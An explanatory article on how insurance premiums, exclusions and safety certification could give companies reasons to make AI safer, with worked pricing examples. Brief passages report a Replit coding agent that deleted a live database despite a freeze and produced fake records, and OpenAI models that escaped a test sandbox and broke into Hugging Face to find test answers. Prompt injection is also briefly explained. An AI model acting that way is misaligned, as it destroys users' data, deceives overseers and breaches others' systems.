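# Insurance premium discounts and certification as incentives for AI safety

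## How a premium discount is supposed to make AI safer

Premium discounts for safety certification are a proposed way to give companies a financial reason to make their artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer. A company that builds or uses AI would buy insurance against the damage its systems may do, and would pay less if it held a safety certificate, which is an outside auditor's statement that the company or one of its systems meets a written standard. The government would not have to write the standard or inspect anyone, but the law would still have to make companies pay for the harm they cause.

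The idea comes from older kinds of insurance. Car owners often get a discount for fitting an anti-theft device. In the United States, fire underwriters founded the body that drafts many of the fire and building codes that state and local governments enact. For that reason, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the insurance industry as a de facto regulator, though legal scholars dispute how well insurers regulate.

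Applied to AI, the reasoning runs in five steps:

1. Courts can make a company pay for harm that its AI causes.
2. The company buys insurance against that cost.
3. The insurer charges less where the risk is lower.
4. The insurer uses certificates to find out where the risk is lower.
5. The company adopts the certified practices to get the lower price.

### The terms, by way of a house

AI insurance uses the same terms as other insurance, so home insurance can illustrate them. The *premium* is the price of a policy, usually for one year. Insurers in Massachusetts collected about $3.6 billion in premiums on some 2.1 million home policies, or roughly $1,700 per policy, according to the state Division of Insurance's *Annual Home Insurance Report for Calendar Year 2024*.

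An insurer bases a premium on the *expected loss*, the average yearly cost of claims, which is how often they occur times the average cost of each. If one house in a hundred has a fire or a burst pipe each year and the average bill is $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a house. With a premium of $1,700, the *loss ratio* (claims paid as a share of premiums collected) is about 59 per cent. The other $700 has to cover salaries, commissions, a cushion against bad years, and profit.

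*Underwriting* is an insurer's decision about whether to cover an applicant, on what terms and at what price. For a house, the underwriter may ask about the age of the wiring and the distance to the nearest fire station, then charge more for an old timber building or refuse to cover it.

Policies also leave part of the loss with the owner. The *deductible* is the part of each loss that the owner pays. With a $1,000 deductible, the insurer pays $14,000 for a kitchen fire that does $15,000 of damage. The *limit* is the most that the policy will pay. If the limit is $400,000 and the house costs $500,000 to rebuild, the owner pays the remaining $100,000.

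Deductibles and limits exist partly because of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care once someone else pays for the loss. An owner with full fire cover, for example, may stop paying to have the chimney swept. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers improve safety only where their efforts to reduce losses outweigh this carelessness. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops AI standards and audits for insurers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the question, though it did not fund the research.

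NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, which US insurance regulators publish, describes *adverse selection* as people with an above-average probability of loss seeking more insurance. If every house costs $1,700 to insure, the owner with new wiring and sprinklers may decide that the price is too high and leave, while the owner with a faulty stove stays. Claims per house then rise, the insurer has to raise its price, and other careful owners leave. A discount for the safer house keeps the careful owner as a customer and gives that owner a reason to stay careful.

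The last term is *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. A company that insures a thousand houses in one valley can pay for ten house fires a year, but not for a wildfire that burns the whole valley. It therefore pays a reinsurer to take on part of that risk, and the reinsurer spreads it over many valleys.

### Own losses and harm to others

*First-party cover* pays for the policyholder's own losses. *Liability cover* pays the compensation a policyholder owes for harming someone else, and usually the legal defence too. A Massachusetts home policy includes both, so it pays for damage to the building and belongings, and also pays if a visitor falls on the stairs and sues.

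One AI failure can produce both kinds of loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by AIUC staff with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers, describes a failure by a coding agent (an AI system that acts with little supervision) from the company Replit. The agent had been told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and then produced about 4,000 fake records. For the business that owned the data, the damage is a first-party loss. If that business sued Replit, Replit would face a liability claim.

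Fire insurance mostly covers the policyholder's own losses (first-party cover), whereas the proposals for AI rest mainly on liability insurance, which covers harm to others. This weakens the comparison in one respect. Trout (2025) makes the general point that people with first-party insurance have a reason to take care whatever the policy says, because money cannot repair some of the harm they would suffer. A homeowner with generous cover, for example, still does not want to be in a burning house. A company whose AI system injures a stranger has less reason of this kind to take care, so moral hazard is typically greater with liability insurance.

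Unlike a fire insurer, which pays when a house burns, a liability insurer pays only if the victim discovers the harm, traces it to the policyholder and can press a claim. The insurer can therefore cut its costs by making harm less likely or by making it harder to prove. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that insurers sometimes make harm harder to prove in cyber insurance, where they have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, for fear of creating evidence of negligence.

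In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that liability insurers supervise product safety better than first-party insurers can. A health insurer rarely knows which power tools its members buy, but a product liability insurer deals with one manufacturer at a time and asks how it designs, inspects and tests its goods. An insurer of AI companies would be in much the same position as the product liability insurer.

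### What each step needs

A premium discount can encourage safety only if the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. A Canadian tribunal, for example, ordered Air Canada to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had invented. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a submission on a draft report about AI policy in California, argue that companies have no reason to buy cover if they don't expect courts to hold them liable. They think compulsory insurance would not fix this, because where gaps in the law or weak enforcement let companies avoid the cost of harm, insurers avoid it too, and premiums no longer reflect the risk.

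Their argument raises a problem for some certification schemes. California's SB 813, a bill that failed in 2026, would have shielded certified AI developers from lawsuits. Such a shield gives developers a strong reason to get certified, but it also removes much of the liability that the insurer was supposed to price.

The company must then prefer insurance to going without, which requires it to have enough to lose. The standard worked example comes from *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell. A business has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, so full cover priced at the expected loss costs $10,000. If the business owns only $20,000, it can never lose more than that. It may well decline the insurance, because $8,000 of the premium would buy compensation for victims that it could not have paid anyway. It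 may also skip precautions. Spending $1,000 to cut the chance of harm from 10 to 7 per cent prevents $3,000 of expected harm but reduces the business's own expected loss by only $600.

Pressure from customers can also lead AI vendors to adopt safeguards. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and need safeguards to get the insurance. All three have ties to AIUC, so this is the sellers' account of their own market. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors cite some survey support for the demand, a Geneva Association report in which over 90 per cent of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent extra for it. The respondents did not have to buy anything, so their answers are weaker evidence than purchases.

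For the insurer to charge less where risk is lower, it must be able to see the precaution. Shavell's numbers show how much turns on this. Give the same business enough assets to pay for the harm in full, and let the insurer sell at a price equal to the expected loss:

| Policy | Premium | Spent on the precaution | Average loss the business pays itself | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, insurer sees the precaution | $7,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
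| Full cover, insurer cannot see it | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $60,000 of cover, insurer cannot see it | $4,200 | $1,000 | $2,800 | $8,000 |

When the insurer can see the precaution, the business spends $1,000 on it to save $3,000 in premium. When the insurer cannot see it, full cover costs $10,000 with or without the precaution, so the business does not take it. Partial cover restores the incentive, because the business now stands to lose $40,000 of its own money and a 3-point fall in the chance of harm is worth $1,200 to it. But the business keeps a 7 per cent chance of a $40,000 bill, which is the risk it wanted insurance to remove. On these figures, a business that cares only about average cost has to keep at least a third of the loss before the precaution pays for itself.

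A certificate is meant to move companies from the second row of that table to the first. This works only if certified companies have lower expected claims than similar uncertified companies, and if the insurer can trust the auditor. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors see certificates as a cheaper and more reliable source than the questionnaires insurers usually send out, which applicants often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. They accept that a certificate alone cannot determine the premium, because the same certified agent is a far greater risk when it trades securities for a brokerage than when it summarises documents inside a law firm.

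*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, questions whether certification can be trusted when the developer chooses and pays the certifier, as it would in several current proposals for private oversight of AI. An auditor that refuses to certify its clients can expect to lose them. The essay contrasts this with car safety ratings in the United States, where insurers fund the institute that rates the cars. Insurers also pay the claims after a crash, so they lose money if the institute rates a dangerous car too highly.

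Finally, the discount has to be worth more to the company than the practice costs. Ben-Shahar and Logue regard this as an advantage over ordinary regulation, because the insurer only puts a price on the reduction in risk and each policyholder decides whether the measure is worth its cost. Their example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, for which insurers often take 20 per cent off the premium. On a premium of $1,500 that is $300 a year, so a $700 device would pay for itself in the third year. A driver who plans to sell the car next spring can sensibly refuse it.

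The same freedom means that a small discount changes little. If the insurer in Shavell's example kept most of the $3,000 saving and passed on only $800, the business would reject the precaution, which costs $1,000. Competition between insurers is supposed to prevent this, since a rival could win the customer by passing on more of the saving.

### Discount, condition of cover, or neither

An insurer can offer a discount to customers who have a certificate, or it can refuse to cover those who don't. An article on the legal site Lawfare gives an everyday example of each approach. People drive carefully to lower their car premiums, but they install smoke detectors and sprinklers so that they can buy fire insurance at all.

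A company offered a discount for certification compares the saving with the cost of the audit and the safeguards, and may choose to stay uncertified and pay more. If certification is a condition of coverage, the company could lose the whole policy and any contract that requires one. This is a much stronger incentive for a vendor whose customers insist on insurance, but hardly any incentive for a company that can do without it. A condition also gives no reward for exceeding the minimum standard, and insurers competing hard for customers will be tempted to waive it. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors want both a minimum standard that every policyholder must meet and lower premiums for safeguards beyond it.

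Insurers can enforce safety conditions after an accident as well as before selling a policy. Shavell notes that an insurer that cannot monitor its customers all year can write a policy that pays nothing if the customer turns out not to have taken the agreed precautions, and that this gives the same incentive as a premium that depends on care. Certificates already work somewhat like this in cyber insurance, where an insurer may dispute a claim from a company that misrepresented its certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, or let it lapse.

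The insurer can also ignore the certificate. According to *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a trade commentary from Insurance Thought Leadership, technology companies can buy a standard policy against professional mistakes with an AI clause added, and the insurer sets the premium by revenue, headcount, sector and past claims without assessing how the AI behaves. This premium still rises as the company grows, so it puts some price on the amount of risky activity, which Trout's 2026 article considers a useful check in itself. But the premium doesn't reward care, because two companies of the same size, sector and claims record pay the same amount even if one has also paid for an audit to become certified.

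## What insurers cover and exclude when AI causes harm

Companies want insurance for AI because people have started to sue them over what their AI systems do. In one of the larger claims, Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is suing Google over the AI summary above Google's search results. The summary falsely stated that the state attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River puts its lost sales for 2024 at $24 million and is suing for $110 million, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025).

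Two other cases in the CSIS analysis concern harm to individuals. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing its developer, OpenAI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action, a job applicant alleges that hiring software discriminates. Andrews reports in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that the cyber insurer Coalition found chatbots in 5 per cent of the web privacy claims it analysed. The claimants alleged under a 1969 Florida law that the chatbot's supplier had intercepted their conversations without consent.

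AI agents also lead to claims over actions that nobody authorised. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment, with safety guardrails switched off. The models got out, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and moved through its systems for about four days in search of the test answers. They touched no customer data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. CSIS reported in September that OpenAI had not agreed.

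These cases are not typical of the lawsuits so far. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Romanosky and Robinson, 2026) compared lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) with recorded incidents. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026). Of 713 incidents in a separate database, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Deepfake victims often have no solvent company to sue, and a copyright suit over training data has little to do with how safely a product behaves. At most 40 per cent of the lawsuits RAND counted, then, involve the kind of liability that a safety discount depends on.

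The share of AI-related cases that involve patent and copyright claims depends on the database. Insurance Journal (2026) cites figures from the broker Gallagher that put it at only about 23 per cent. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that Gallagher Re, the group's reinsurance arm, counted a 978 per cent increase in US generative AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. But the starting number was small because 2021 was the year before ChatGPT appeared, and one of the partners in that report, Testudo, sells AI insurance.

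### Who the law makes pay

European Union member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It counts software and AI systems as products, so a victim has to prove that the system was defective but not that its maker was careless. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help a business in Wolf River's position or a rejected job applicant. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, argues that the reform keeps the limits that made the 1985 version largely ineffective.

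A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in July 2025. For harm outside the product rules, claimants in Europe still depend on each country's law.

Some US bills would increase AI developers' liability and others would reduce it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue the developer under federal law. Under Ohio's House Bill 628, courts would presume that a developer that passed an outside check was not liable for harm in the category checked, unless the claimant had clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of lying to the verifier. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, in which verification counts as evidence in a civil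 case.

Who pays also depends on contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if the customer faces a much larger claim, and CSIS notes that other developers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property claims, for which the big developers compensate their customers. Insurance against technology errors may not help either. It is meant for companies that supply technology, and the law firm Honigman thinks it probably does not protect a company that only uses a vendor's tool.

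### Silent cover

Many companies already hold policies that might pay for AI harm because the policies neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers call this *silent cover*. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes the same figure to the report on AI agents that AIUC led. Aon employees co-wrote that report, so this is probably one estimate rather than two. The figure is hard to check because insurers have not measured a risk they never set out to cover. PYMNTS adds that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies.

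When a policy is silent on AI, whether it pays depends on wording written for other kinds of losses. The table draws on *The AI Exclusion Wave* (National Law Review) and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Older policy | AI loss it might cover | What the insurer could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | An AI-controlled machine injures a visitor | Whether the injury counts as an accident |
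| Professional liability | A consultant passes on wrong advice from an AI tool | Whether relying on the tool is a professional service |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about the company's AI | Whether the directors knew the claims were false |
| Employment practices liability | Hiring software rejects applicants unfairly | Whether the wording reaches a decision that no person made |
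| Cyber | An attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing customer data | Whether this is unauthorised access to a computer system |

Coverage for a single event can also depend on more than one policy. Fraudsters took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024 by imitating its executives on a video call. Leung and colleagues point out that a deepfake policy may pay for the response to such an attack, while coverage of the stolen money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy.

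Policyholders can lose disputes over older policy wording. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. But older policies that don't mention AI can also benefit policyholders. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, an article by insurance lawyers, observes that many older policies provide broad cover without any AI exclusion, whereas a new AI policy may define its subject so narrowly that it leaves gaps.

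Silent cover is the worst arrangement for safety incentives because the insurer may have to pay for AI harm but has not asked about the AI, so its price cannot reward safer practice. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, found that underwriters collected little information about customers' AI use and often did not know whether a customer used AI at all.

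### What the exclusions take away

Insurers can end this uncertainty by excluding AI. In the United States many of them use wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, whose standard forms appear in more than 80 per cent of property and casualty policies. Since January 2026 ISO has offered optional clauses that an insurer can attach to a general liability policy. Verisk described three of them to Insurance Journal:

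- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. *Personal and advertising injury* includes libel, slander and some copyright claims over adverts.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so the policy can still pay if someone gets hurt.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and finished work.

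Suppose a builder asks a chatbot to work out how much weight a balcony can bear, and the balcony later collapses and injures someone. An ordinary general liability policy would usually pay for the builder's lawyers and the injured person's compensation, up to the limit. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer could refuse to pay for either. This is true even if the builder did the rest of the job without AI, because the clause depends only on whether the claim arose out of AI. Rosanes makes the same point in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* about a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate.

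Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could therefore lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Hamilton has used an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse.

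State regulators have mostly approved insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. The Information reported in April 2026 that they had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by large insurers' subsidiaries. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 exclusion records across every state except Minnesota by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

These numbers measure permission to use the clauses, but a clause affects a customer only when the insurer attaches it to that customer's policy. AIG, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, but it has no current plans to use the AI exclusion, according to CSIS. Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and RAND has no data on this.

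Aon's 90 per cent estimate concerns only the AI risk that insurers do carry, which explains why a table reproduced by CSIS seems to contradict it. The table, adapted from Aon's own earlier work, sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and only 13 as available. It gives every combination the same weight, even where nobody would expect that kind of policy to cover that risk. Bodily injury from faulty AI is a single risk in the table, and general liability and product liability policies still cover it unless the insurer has added an exclusion.

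A company whose policy excludes AI harm must pay for that harm itself, so it may still have reason to be careful. The danger is that businesses that own less than the harm they could cause, like the one in Shavell's example, will be careless. An insurer that excludes AI harm has no AI claims to pay, so it gains nothing by asking for a safety certificate or rewarding one.

### Policies written for AI

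A small number of companies sell *affirmative cover*, policies that expressly cover AI losses. Several of them are managing general agents, which design and sell policies backed by insurers' money.

| Policy | When it pays | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A model performs worse than a level agreed in advance | Companies that build or use AI |
| Armilla | A system underperforms, gives false output or breaks regulations | Companies whose models pass Armilla's tests |
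| Testudo | Someone brings a legal claim over generative AI | Medium-sized and large companies that use it |
| HSB | AI causes injury or damage that general liability may not cover | Small businesses |
| AIUC | An AI agent fails and causes a loss | Companies certified against AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard |
| Cowbell, from 1 January 2027 | An "AI Incident" occurs | Small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents |

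The event that triggers a payout matters as much as the list of risks. Munich Re's policy, on sale since 2018, backs a promise that the policyholder makes to its own customers. A software company might promise that its tool will misread no more than 2 per cent of invoices. If the rate reaches 5 per cent, the company owes its customers whatever the guarantee specifies, and Munich Re covers the cost. Nobody has to prove negligence, because the parties agreed on the measurement beforehand. Testudo's policy, by contrast, covers litigation, so it pays nothing for a loss that never leads to a legal claim.

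Cowbell's definition of an "AI Incident" is broader. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists cases where an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output. The policy may pay the company's own costs, such as money a manipulated agent sends to a fraudster or usage charges an agent runs up in an endless loop. It may also pay for claims by others over discrimination, copyright or injury.

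Coverage limits are modest compared with the largest claims. Munich Re and AIUC offer up to $50 million, and Armilla up to $25 million. Wolf River's claim against Google is for more than $100 million, and the biggest AI developers face claims in the billions.

Sellers also refuse to cover some of the risks that worry people most. Armilla's head of policy told Newsmax that the company does not cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications. AXA XL's generative AI addition to its cyber policy protects companies that build or run their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. The law firm Ropes & Gray finds that specialist insurers at Lloyd's often decline to cover language models at all because they consider the models too unpredictable to price.

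Bloomberg Law's lawyers describe policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the policyholder cannot explain, which arguably include all large language models. The AIUC-led report recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at the company that supplied the underlying model, since one such failure could hit thousands of policyholders at once. A business that rents its model from a big developer may therefore buy an AI policy and still have no cover for a fault in the model.

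An AI policy's advertising is a poor guide to what the policy will pay for. Leung and colleagues checked 55 kinds of AI threat against the public material for 26 products, older policies and exclusions. They counted 44 threats as expressly covered by AIUC, 30 by Armilla, 22 by Testudo and 12 by Munich Re. They counted a threat as covered if the marketing named it or used a broad enough phrase, and they warn that the contracts would support far fewer. EconoFact, a site where academics explain economic policy, adds that older policies may already have covered many of the same risks.

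Even so, these sellers are the most likely to examine the AI before they insure it. Armilla tests models for weaknesses, and AIUC requires its own certificate before it will insure an agent. They are still a small part of the market. RAND found no standalone AI policy in the admitted market, where insurers hold a state licence and file their policy wording with regulators. The Deloitte Center for Financial Services forecasts that AI insurance premiums worldwide could reach $4.8 billion by 2032.

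### The dispute over exclusions

In October 2026 Nick Studer, the head of insurance broking at Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, negotiates for the companies that buy cover. Studer argued that exclusions would make cover less certain and cause more disputes, and said Marsh would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. But the letter, which the Wall Street Journal saw, accepts that autonomous agents create new risks that brokers, insurers and clients will have to manage together.

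Insurers have reason to take a threat from Marsh seriously because they compete for its clients. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions quickly. But she also told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy hard to sell when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

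Insurers answer that they cannot take on a risk without being paid for it. Lam argues that an underwriter who cannot exclude AI may refuse the customer altogether, so the exclusion keeps the rest of the policy available. According to Carrier Management (2026), a February 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re found that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, and called for specific exclusions. Lockton Re produced the report with Armilla, which sells separate AI coverage as an alternative.

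Insurers' strongest argument for excluding AI harm is that they lack information about the risk. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of whether a risk is insurable, and generative AI failed three parts. The largest possible loss has no clear ceiling, the average loss is unstable, and the customer knows far more about its AI than the insurer does. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its AI confidently stated a falsehood, while Google faces a $110 million claim over the same kind of error.

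Chubb, which can use the Verisk clauses, advises its customers to treat AI as something that makes existing losses faster and larger rather than as a separate risk. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that insurers are already paying some AI claims under older policies and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance.

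Gregory Allen argues in the CSIS paper that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited, so the exclusions amount to a regulation that nobody voted for. That goes further than the evidence, since companies have so far adopted AI quickly without knowing whether their policies would pay. The first of Allen's four proposals is a federal database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and a new law could compel reports of severe ones. Insurers would then have some record of how often AI systems fail and what the failures cost.

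The second proposal is a working group of state and federal officials on AI exclusions. It would recommend how broad the exclusions should be, identify which risks US businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber losses from 2020. Allen concedes that the deadline would lead insurers to add some exclusions, but thinks customers who can see a gap in their coverage will demand insurance that fills it. The third proposal is a government backstop for AI catastrophes, which would pay only after private insurers and the industry had paid their share.

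Allen's fourth proposal comes closest to a premium discount. States would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers would no longer have to rely on what applicants told them. Connecticut will license up to five such organisations in a pilot from July 2027. Allen suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could use existing powers to encourage insurers to lower premiums, or restore cover, for verified systems. The non-profit Fathom devised the verification model and sponsored Allen's paper.

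## How insurers price AI liability

Allen proposes that insurers charge less for verified AI systems but does not settle how much less. To set the discount, an insurer has to estimate what a system will cost it in claims and how far the verified safeguards lower that cost. It has few claims records for AI on which to base these estimates, unlike for cars or houses.

### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues reduce the calculation to one schematic formula:

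*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

- *Severity* is the average cost of an incident.
- *Probability* is how often incidents happen per unit of use, for example per thousand conversations.
- *Exposure* is how much the customer uses its AI.
- *System* raises or lowers the price for features of the AI system, such as its safeguards and how much it can do without approval.
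- *Sector* adjusts for the industry in which the system works.
- *Accumulation loading* is an extra charge for *correlated loss*, meaning losses that strike many customers at once from one cause.
- *Profit margin* is the share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit.

Severity, probability and exposure multiplied together give the expected loss. The other terms turn the expected loss into a price.

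The formula has no term for expenses, such as the cost of testing. An insurer can allow for these by dividing the expected loss by the share of the premium left for claims. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a slide presentation by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues on the prices that US insurers file with state regulators, gives an example. An insurer expected 0.20 per cent of its small-business customers to claim for a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800, so the expected loss was $99.60 per customer. The insurer reserved 35 per cent of the premium as a profit load, which left 65 per cent for claims, and $99.60 ÷ 0.65 gives a premium of $153.

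### What an incident costs

Public databases of AI incidents rarely record costs in dollars, so Trout and colleagues expect insurers to estimate severity from their own private records and from similar incidents that did not involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text, leaks data, gives bad financial advice or defames someone creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. The comparison is weaker where AI changes the scale of the harm, for example when a chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 10,000 customers in a day, which one employee could not do.

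When setting a premium, an insurer counts only its share of each loss, after the deductible. If a customer has one $5,000 loss and one $35,000 loss, the average loss is $20,000. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing for the first and $25,000 for the second, so its average cost is $12,500.

Insurers can learn little from past incidents about the largest claim a new system could cause, so Trout and colleagues propose *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. The testers might try to make a support chatbot reveal customer records or approve a payment it should refuse. If the chatbot withstands sustained attack, the insurer can give less weight to the most expensive kinds of claim.

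### Why revenue is a poor measure of exposure

Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue or company size. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $50 million. One occasionally uses an AI tool to summarise internal documents, while the other lets AI agents answer all its customers. If insurers price by revenue, they charge both the same premium, so the light user pays part of the heavy user's cost and has a reason to drop the cover.

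Trout and colleagues would rather measure use directly, by counting requests to the AI model or the amount of text it processes. Some commercial motor insurers already collect driving data automatically in this way. The companies that supply AI models and cloud computing hold much of the information, and they could also show an insurer:

- which version of the model a customer runs
- whether the customer has switched off the supplier's content filter
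- how often an agent makes payments or changes outside systems
- whether a customer-service tool has started to give financial advice.

Customers may not agree to share all this. Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers and wrote the Insurance Thought Leadership commentary, reports that policyholders resist giving insurers internal data because they fear the insurer will use it against them in a claim dispute.

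The amount of use is still an incomplete measure of risk, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task from the customer's assets, the type of work and the log of what the agent did. On 25,000 simulated tasks, this method reduced the average pricing error to $569 a task, from $17,700 with one flat price per product. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000.

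The researchers built the portfolio behind those figures and assigned its losses by their own rules. The figures show how badly a flat price can misjudge customers if those rules are right. The evidence from real logs is more modest. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the researchers' risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Xu and colleagues also conclude that an insurer can price an agent only in a defined role with fixed permissions, because an agent that is allowed to do anything leaves no comparable records.

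### Adjustments for the system and the sector

A property insurer in a fire-prone area looks at the slope of the land, the usual wind and how close the brush grows to the house. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to adjust prices in similar detail, based on whether a system deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and whether it works alone or with other agents.

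Safeguards of the same type can differ greatly in strength. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Some defences try to recognise the malicious text, but an inventive attacker can get past them. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, keep the instructions that control the agent separate from the data it reads, which guarantees that some attacks cannot work. Trout and colleagues think the stronger defence should earn a larger discount. They cite premium differences of up to about 40 per cent in nuclear insurance and discounts of up to 25 per cent in cyber insurance, but these figures don't measure whether such savings change what buyers do.

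The sector adjustment raises the price for industries where the same mistake would cost more. In financial services, for example, an AI agent's error can lead to regulatory penalties and trading losses.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, an insurer can reward the same safeguard twice. Suppose a filter cuts errors by 25 per cent and the insurer has already lowered the probability in the formula to match. If the insurer then takes another 25 per cent off for the filter, the premium falls by about 44 per cent in total, although expected claims fall by only 25 per cent.

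### The charge for correlated loss

Trout and colleagues describe the accumulation loading as the most uncertain part of the price and the part where traditional methods help least. They think accumulation risk is low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly.

Their formula multiplies the expected loss by the loading, but an insurer could instead add a separate charge. Xu and colleagues add one based on the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates companies adopting AI, also adds a charge for extreme losses. The simulated insurer raises its prices further after a run of claims or when its own capital is low, so a customer's premium can rise even though its AI is as safe as before.

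How an insurer sets the loading, the charge it adds to expected loss, affects how large a safety discount can be. If the loading is a multiple of expected loss, a customer that halves its expected loss also halves its loading. If the loading covers a fault in a model that thousands of companies share, one customer's controls may do nothing to reduce it.

### How insurers estimate probability from past claims

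For most kinds of insurance, insurers estimate probability by counting past losses. If 100,000 insured cars had 5,000 accidents last year, the insurer starts from 5 per cent. It cannot do this for a single customer, because a company with no claims last year may have been careful or lucky.

Insurers solve this with *credibility weighting*, which blends the customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

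*estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average*

The weight *Z* lies between 0 and 1 and is usually calculated as *Z* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*). *w* is the amount of experience the insurer has with this customer, for example in years or miles. *K* is the typical year-to-year variation in one customer's results, divided by the variation in true risk between customers. The more results depend on luck rather than real differences between customers, the larger *K* is, and the more experience the insurer needs before it relies on a customer's own record more than the group's.

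If *K* equals one year of experience, the customer's own record counts for half of the estimate after one year and three-quarters after three years.

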